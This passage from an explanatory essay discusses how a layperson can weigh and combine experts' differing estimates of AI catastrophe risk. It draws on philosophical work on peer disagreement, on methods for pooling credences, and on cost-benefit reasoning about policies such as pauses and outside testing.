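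Concerned experts can answer that many of them examined the arguments critically before accepting them, which would give their agreement some independent value. A layperson should give that agreement more weight than one expert's opinion but far less than the same number of independent opinions, and she has no good way to be more exact.

### Companies that warn and sell

An expert's interests can distort their honest opinions as well as lead them to lie. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

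Critics suspect AI companies of issuing warnings as advertising, since saying that a product might overpower humanity makes it sound impressive. Companies also stand to gain from regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. Both motives would lead companies to give higher estimates of AI's power, and therefore of its danger.

The drug studies suggest the opposite bias. A company normally wants people to think its product is safe, and so do employees who own shares. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that investors sold shares and prices fell when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed a slowdown in September 2026. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which makes marketing a less likely motive. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic helped to start that month's debate, says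 that executives moderate their language for the press and express more fear in private. That is one former employee's account, but it is consistent with the executives' financial interests.

Companies probably exaggerate what their systems will soon be able to do and understate how likely those systems are to cause a disaster. That is a reason to be more skeptical of an executive's prediction about what next year's model will do than of his admission that it might be dangerous, particularly when the admission harms his interests.

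Safety researchers have interests too. Goldman warns that members of a research community may overstate their evidence to outsiders to win funding, and a safety institute would struggle to raise money if it said AI was safe. This bias favours higher estimates of risk, though many of these researchers could presumably earn more by building AI systems.

A layperson who distrusts everyone with a stake in AI can look at people with less of one. Half of those AI Impacts surveyed put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the account of the MIT project, only 4% of the experts whose employer is listed worked at a leading AI company, while 45% worked at universities.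 Company marketing could still have influenced the academics indirectly, but they had no shares to protect.

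## How to combine one's own view with the experts'

A sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and a well-informed researcher puts it at 10%. Each has followed the other's argument and thinks it contains a mistake. The sceptic could keep her 1%, adopt the researcher's 10%, or settle on another figure. Philosophers have defended each of these options, mostly with examples about horse races and restaurant bills, where it is easier to see what a sensible person would do.

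### Giving an equal equal weight

Two friends watch the finish of a horse race from the same spot. One is sure that Horse A won, and the other is just as sure that Horse B did. Before they disagreed, each thought the other was as good a judge of such finishes as herself. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that each should now think the other is as likely to be right as she is. He calls this the equal weight view. It applies to epistemic peers, people who are as well informed about a question as you are and as good at judging it.

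He argues that favouring one's own judgement leads to absurdity. Suppose one of two friends gives her own judgement a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will believe that she was right in about seventy of them and that she is the better judge, without having checked who was right in any of them.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who work out in their heads what each of five diners owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Christensen thinks both should now consider the two answers about equally likely, however sure each felt of their own answer.

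Christensen also raises a difficult case for his own view. Suppose the friend announces that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Nobody should take that answer seriously, even from someone with an excellent record. Christensen replies that the diner has a reason to distrust the $450 besides her own sum. She has made a very reliable check, that a share can't exceed the total, and her friend evidently hasn't. In general, he thinks people should judge who is more likely to have made a mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Under this rule, the diner can discount her friend's answer because he has had four glasses of wine, but not because her own calculation came to $43.

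The sceptic therefore can't dismiss the researcher by saying that only a muddled person would believe in an AI catastrophe. She may discount his figure if his funding depends on it, or if he has been wrong about similar things. When equally able people rejected Peter van Inwagen's political opinions, he justified keeping them by supposing that he had "some sort of incommunicable insight" that the others lacked. Christensen criticises this reasoning, which the others could equally have applied to themselves.

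The rule is harder to apply when people disagree about many connected questions. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who are political opposites and disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls and when doctors may withhold treatment, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. If Ann sets those questions aside along with abortion, she has too little left to judge Beth by, and the equal weight view doesn't determine how much weight she should give Beth's opinion.

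The sceptics and concerned participants who spent eight weeks together were in much the same position, because they disagreed about so many connected questions. Elga accepts that in practice his view means deferring most to people who already agree with you on related questions. This is a weakness here, because people who share the sceptic's assumptions will tend to share her blind spots.

### What the evidence supports

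In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal weight view and defends the total evidence view, on which the evidence two people started from still counts after they discover that they disagree. Suppose two equally good forecasters study the same data, which in fact support a 20% chance of rain. One says 20% and the other says 80%. Under the equal weight view, they would split the difference and both end up at 50%, regardless of which forecast the data supported. On Kelly's view, they should end up below 50% because the data support the lower forecast.

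The objection is stronger when both forecasters make a mistake. If the data support 20% but they say 70% and 90%, averaging their forecasts takes them to 80%. It would be strange if two people who had both reasoned badly could make their opinion reasonable just by learning each other's forecasts.

A forecaster who has read the data correctly can't tell that from his own confidence, since one who misread them feels just as sure. Christensen imagines a diner who calculates his share of the bill as $43 while 17 companions, all brilliant at arithmetic, get $45. He would be irrational to stay as confident as before, even if $43 is correct. Kelly's later view allows for this, because the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence. The two views therefore differ most when only one or two people disagree.

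Kelly is also inclined to think that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable credence. If so, the sceptic and the researcher might both be entitled to their figures. Christensen replies with a case in which someone has to act on one of the figures. Two doctors have studied the same patient. One puts the chance that a certain theory explains the symptoms at 65%, the other at 35%, and the treatment the theory calls for is agonising. The first doctor can hardly grant that his colleague's figure is exactly as well supported as his own and still order the treatment because he happens to hold the higher one.

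### Authorities and advisers

Experts are often better judges than the people who consult them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that when someone is an authority for me, her opinion should replace my own reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. The argument for this is that I would otherwise do worse. Say an expert answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, I answer 70 correctly, and our mistakes are unrelated. If I always adopt her answer, I score 90. If I keep my own answer in one out of three disagreements, I score about 83.

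But my own view is still worth keeping, because on the same figures the expert is right 95% of the time when we agree and only 79% of the time when we disagree. If I discard my view, I can't tell these cases apart, so I will be too confident in her answer when we disagree and not confident enough when we agree.

Authorities can also make absurd claims. Elga defers to his local weather forecaster, but if she became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He could not do that if her opinion had replaced everything he knew about weather. A defender of Zagzebski can say that such a forecaster is no longer an authority, but people have to use their own judgement to notice this.

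Jennifer Lackey, in her 2018 chapter *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, says we should treat experts as advisers, who offer their opinions as evidence, explain their reasons, and leave the listener to weigh them. But some listeners are bad at weighing. A patient who balances a surgeon's advice against his own hunch will often do worse than one who just follows the advice.

Lackey's view works better when experts disagree, as they do about AI. If a layperson treats experts as authorities, and one says 1% while another says 50%, each opinion is supposed to replace her own reasons, so she has none left for choosing between them. Kelly would send her back to the evidence, but she consulted the experts because she couldn't assess it. The equal weight view also covers people who are better or worse judges than oneself, but she has to decide how good each expert is, and nobody has a track record on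 AI catastrophe that would settle that. She can still listen to both as advisers, give more weight to the one who answers objections better, and then look for a sensible way to combine their numbers with hers.

### Combining 1% and 10%

The simplest method is to take the average, which is 5.5%. That is the right answer if the sceptic thinks that, as in the restaurant bill example, she and the researcher looked at the same evidence and one of them judged it correctly, with each equally likely to be the one who did.

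However, *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes some strange effects of averaging as a general method. For example, the result depends on the order in which she meets people. If she averages her 1% with one colleague's 10%, and then averages the result with another colleague's 50%, she ends up at about 28%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends up at about 18%.

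Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 99 and the researcher's are 1 to 9. The product is 1 to 891, and its square root is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. This method treats going from 0.1% to 1% as about as big a step as going from 1% to 10%, which suits small probabilities. But one extremely confident person can dominate the result. If nine people say 10% and a tenth says one in a billion, their average is 9% but their geometric mean is 1.7%. If the tenth says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other nine say.

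Both methods produce a figure between 1% and 10%, but sometimes the right answer lies outside the range. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, imagines an urn that holds 25 white marbles and 25 black ones. Carmen secretly marks one and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. She shows the jar to Ivy, who counts eight white marbles and so should think it 80% likely that the marked one is white. Carmen then swaps the nine unmarked marbles for a fresh random nine and shows the jar to Zack, who also counts eight white.

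Someone who hears that both are at 80% should be 94% sure that the marked marble is white. Each count is a separate piece of evidence that makes white four times as likely as black, so together they make it sixteen times as likely. Staying at 80% would mean ignoring the evidence from one of the jars.

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule for combining credences that works this way. When two people started from the same prior and then gathered separate evidence, it becomes:

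combined odds = her odds × his odds ÷ odds of the shared prior

The table applies it to the sceptic's 1% and the researcher's 10%.

| Shared prior | What her evidence did to the odds | What his evidence did to the odds | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | divided them by 99 | divided them by 9 | 0.11% |
| 10% | divided them by 11 | nothing | 1% |
| 3.2% | divided them by 3.3 | multiplied them by 3.3 | 3.2% |
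| 1% | nothing | multiplied them by 11 | 10% |
| 0.1% | multiplied them by 10 | multiplied them by 111 | 53% |

The two people give the same figures in every row, but the right conclusion ranges from about one in 900 to better than even, depending on their starting estimate. If both started at 50%, the researcher's 10% is reassuring, because he looked into the matter and became much less worried. Her evidence is reassuring too, so the combined evidence puts the risk lower than either of them thought. If both started at 0.1%, his 10% is alarming, because something he found multiplied the odds by 111. She also found something alarming, and the two findings together multiply the odds by about 1,100.

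An expert's figure therefore means little until she knows how much the evidence changed his estimate. She should ask what he thought before he studied the question and what changed his mind. Sceptics and concerned experts often start from very different priors, and when they do, she should adopt only the change in his odds. If he went from 5% to 10%, his evidence roughly doubled his odds. If she started at 1% and doesn't already have that evidence, she should roughly double her odds too, which takes her to about 2%.

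All this assumes that their evidence is separate, but much of the evidence about AI is shared. Suppose they both started at 0.1%, the same report took each of them to 1%, and then he alone learned something that took him to 10%. The figure to divide by is now 1%, and the combined credence is 10% rather than 53%. For intermediate cases that start from 50%, Weatherson suggests a weighted average of the geometric mean and the multiplied figure, with the multiplied figure weighted by the share of the evidence that is separate. If half of it is separate, the combined credence is about 1.7%.

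Some experts would give much the same figure whatever they found. Easwaran and colleagues mention a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about his team, so when he gives it a 60% chance of winning, that is no evidence that it will win. Similarly, a commentator who puts the risk at 10% for every new technology gives the sceptic no evidence about AI.

Multiplying odds can also overshoot. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or comes up heads two times in three, and both put the chance of heads at 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is higher than either kind of coin allows. They should instead combine their opinions about which coin it is, which keeps the chance of heads below two in three. Similarly, if the sceptic and the researcher agree that even the most worrying theory of AI makes a catastrophe only 20% likely, they should pool their views about the theory,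 and their combined estimate should not exceed 20%.

A layperson with no evidence of her own can apply the same rule to two experts. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show that the rule can sometimes settle a disagreement between them. To apply it to AI risk, she would need to know what probability each expert started from and how much of their evidence overlaps, but published estimates rarely include either.

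### When to expect to beat the experts

Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, argued in a 2017 essay, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, that people should give very little special weight to their own conclusions on almost any subject. They should find out what experts think and count their own opinion as one among many, usually a poorly informed one. His main reason is that finding your own argument convincing is weak evidence that you are right, since people who disagree with you find their arguments convincing too. If you overrule experts whenever your own case seems convincing, you will go wrong every time a bad argument convinces you.

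Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out a few weeks later, says that how far to trust experts depends on what they gain by being right. Nobody should expect to outguess the price of a large company's shares, because thousands of traders would make money by correcting a mistake. The people who ran the Bank of Japan had no such incentive. Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money, and he believes they were proved right when the Japanese economy improved after a change of policy. He also writes about his wife's winter depression, which standard light boxes had not cured. He found no study of much brighter light, so he hung up more than a hundred bulbs, and she seemed to get better.

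These stories show that outsiders sometimes beat the experts, but not how often. People remember the times they were right better than the times they were wrong. In the case of the Bank of Japan, Yudkowsky was also choosing between groups of experts, which is easier than beating all of them.

By his test, an outsider seems able to beat the experts on AI catastrophe, because nobody gets rich or famous for giving the correct probability when nobody will know what it was. However, the outsider has no better incentives and usually knows less. The experts' poor incentives are a reason to trust their estimates less, but she still has to show that hers deserve more trust. She could do so by naming what the experts have overlooked and explaining why people in their position would overlook it.

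In 2017 Yudkowsky was more worried about AI than most of the scientists who worked on it, and he used his book to defend an outsider's right to disagree with experts. Now that Hinton and Bengio are worried too, a sceptic of AI risk can use the same argument against them.

Some philosophers think modesty is self-defeating. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that many able philosophers reject the equal weight view. Anyone who holds the view must give these critics' opinion equal weight, and so must become less confident in the view itself. Elga answers, in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), that a basic rule for weighing opinions has to make an exception for itself. He compares it to a magazine that rates consumer magazines, which can't consistently recommend another magazine's ratings over its own.

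The exception is convenient, and a modest person doesn't need it. Suppose modesty tells the sceptic to adopt the experts' estimate of 10%, her own argument gives 1%, and the critics have reduced her confidence in modesty to 70%. If she gives the experts' estimate 70% of the weight and her own 30%, she gets 7.3%. The objection weakens the case for deferring but doesn't justify ignoring everyone else.

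### Two numbers and double counting

Lewis recommends keeping two figures apart. One is your impression, the credence you would have based only on your own reading of the evidence. The other is your view after taking account of what everybody else thinks. The sceptic might say, "My impression is 1%, but allowing for the people who disagree with me, I would act on 4%." She should use the second figure to make decisions and report both to other people.

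Other people need her impression because her second figure already includes their opinions. Easwaran and colleagues give an example with three people. One thinks a claim is 80% likely, and the other two each think it is 60% likely, based on separate evidence. Those two combine their evidence and both move to 69%. If the first person treats the two 69% figures as based on separate evidence, she reaches 95%. If they had told her their original 60% figures instead, she would have reached the correct answer, 90%. A survey of AI researchers that asked for both figures would show how much of their agreement comes from deferring to each other.

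Reporting impressions also lets other people hear doubts. If ten members of a committee each have a private doubt about a safety plan but defer to the other nine, the plan passes unanimously and nobody hears the doubts.

People can double-count an argument as well as an opinion. An online post, *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, collects rough reasons for doubting an existential catastrophe, such as its resemblance to science fiction. Readers replied that these reasons help a person decide whether to look into the subject, but should mostly be set aside once she has examined the arguments. The same applies to an expert's authority. If his only reason for putting the risk at 10% is an argument that a sceptic has already understood and taken into account, she shouldn't count his estimate as a second argument, though it is still some evidence that she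 has misjudged the first.

The easiest mistake is to count the experts' disagreement twice, first as a reason to doubt one's own argument and then as an opinion to combine with one's own. The sceptic from the earlier example puts the risk at 0.01% if her argument is sound and 5% if it is not. At first she is 95% sure that it is sound, so her estimate is about 0.26%. Then she learns that able people reject her argument. They may have seen a failure mode that she missed, so she lowers her confidence in the argument to 80%, and her estimate rises to about 1%. If she then combines that 1% with the researcher's 10% because he may have seen a failure mode that she missed, she raises her estimate twice for the same reason.

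She can use his disagreement to decide how far to trust her argument, or she can form her impression as if she had never heard of him and then combine it with his figure. Doing both counts his disagreement twice, and the size of the error depends on how she combines the figures. Averaging 0.26% with 10% gives 5.1%, and the error raises that only to 5.5%. With the geometric mean, the error nearly doubles her answer, from 1.7% to 3.2%.

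A concerned expert can make the same mistake in the other direction. One commenter on that post thought Yudkowsky's theory implied a risk of about 99%, but lowered his own estimate to about 60% because convincing theories often fail. A listener who then lowers the 60% for the same reason counts it twice.

A second adjustment is legitimate when the reason for it is independent of the experts' disagreement. For example, the sceptic may trust her argument less because people are generally overconfident, which she could have learned from studies of trivia questions. She can test for independence by asking whether she would still make the adjustment if every expert agreed with her.

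### From credence to action

The difference between a 1% risk and a 10% risk matters for some decisions but not others. A precaution is worth taking if the reduction in risk outweighs its drawbacks. To compare the two, one can express the drawbacks in percentage points of risk, by asking how large an increase in the chance of catastrophe would be equally bad. The table does this for three policies, with invented figures.

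| Policy | Share of the risk it removes | Cost, in points of risk | Points removed if the risk is 1% | Points removed if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports and outside testing | 5% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| A pause of several years | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| A permanent ban on advanced computers | 90% | 20 | 0.9 | 9 |

The reports and tests are worthwhile at either figure and the permanent ban is not, so the sceptic and the researcher can agree on these measures without settling their argument about the risk. They will disagree about the pause, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 3.3%. The method of combining their estimates would matter here, since the average of 5.5% favours a pause and the geometric mean of 3.2% narrowly doesn't.

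When a decision is that close, it makes sense to pay for better evidence and keep the option open. The employees' letter of July 2026 fits this approach because it asks for the tools needed to slow down later. A person who puts the risk at 1% can support that request if the tools are cheap enough.

Private choices also differ in how much they depend on the size of the risk. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% should still save for retirement, because she will probably need the money. But if she is choosing between a career in AI safety and one in preventing pandemics, a tenfold difference in her estimate of the risk from AI could easily change her mind.

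Multiplying a probability by the size of a harm stops being a sound guide when the probability is tiny and the harm is vast. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying. The mugger keeps raising the reward until its value, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, exceeds the value of the wallet. Pascal hands over the wallet because he always acts on the result of this multiplication.

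The mugger can name any reward he likes, while Pascal has no evidence to distinguish a chance of one in a quadrillion from a chance a million times smaller. So the answer depends entirely on a number the mugger made up. One proposed remedy is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but a driver who ignores a one-in-a-million risk on each trip has no good way to account for the combined risk of a million trips. Another is to limit how much any outcome can matter, which implies that beyond a certain point additional deaths make no difference.

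A 1% risk of an AI catastrophe is far too large to raise this problem. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that in any one year. The case for precautions at 1% also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive today would mean 80 million expected deaths.

One sceptic in the forecasting study put the risk at one in a billion. At that risk, the same calculation gives eight expected deaths. Someone who still wanted a worldwide pause would have to count the people who might live in the future. If there could be ten million billion of them, the expected loss is ten million lives, and the case for a pause looks strong again. But that case multiplies a guess about the distant future by a probability that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. Before acting on such a calculation, a person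 can check whether she would make the same decision if she counted only people alive today and made the probability ten times smaller. With the figures in the table, incident reports and outside testing pass this check at a risk of 1%, while a pause fails it even at 10%.
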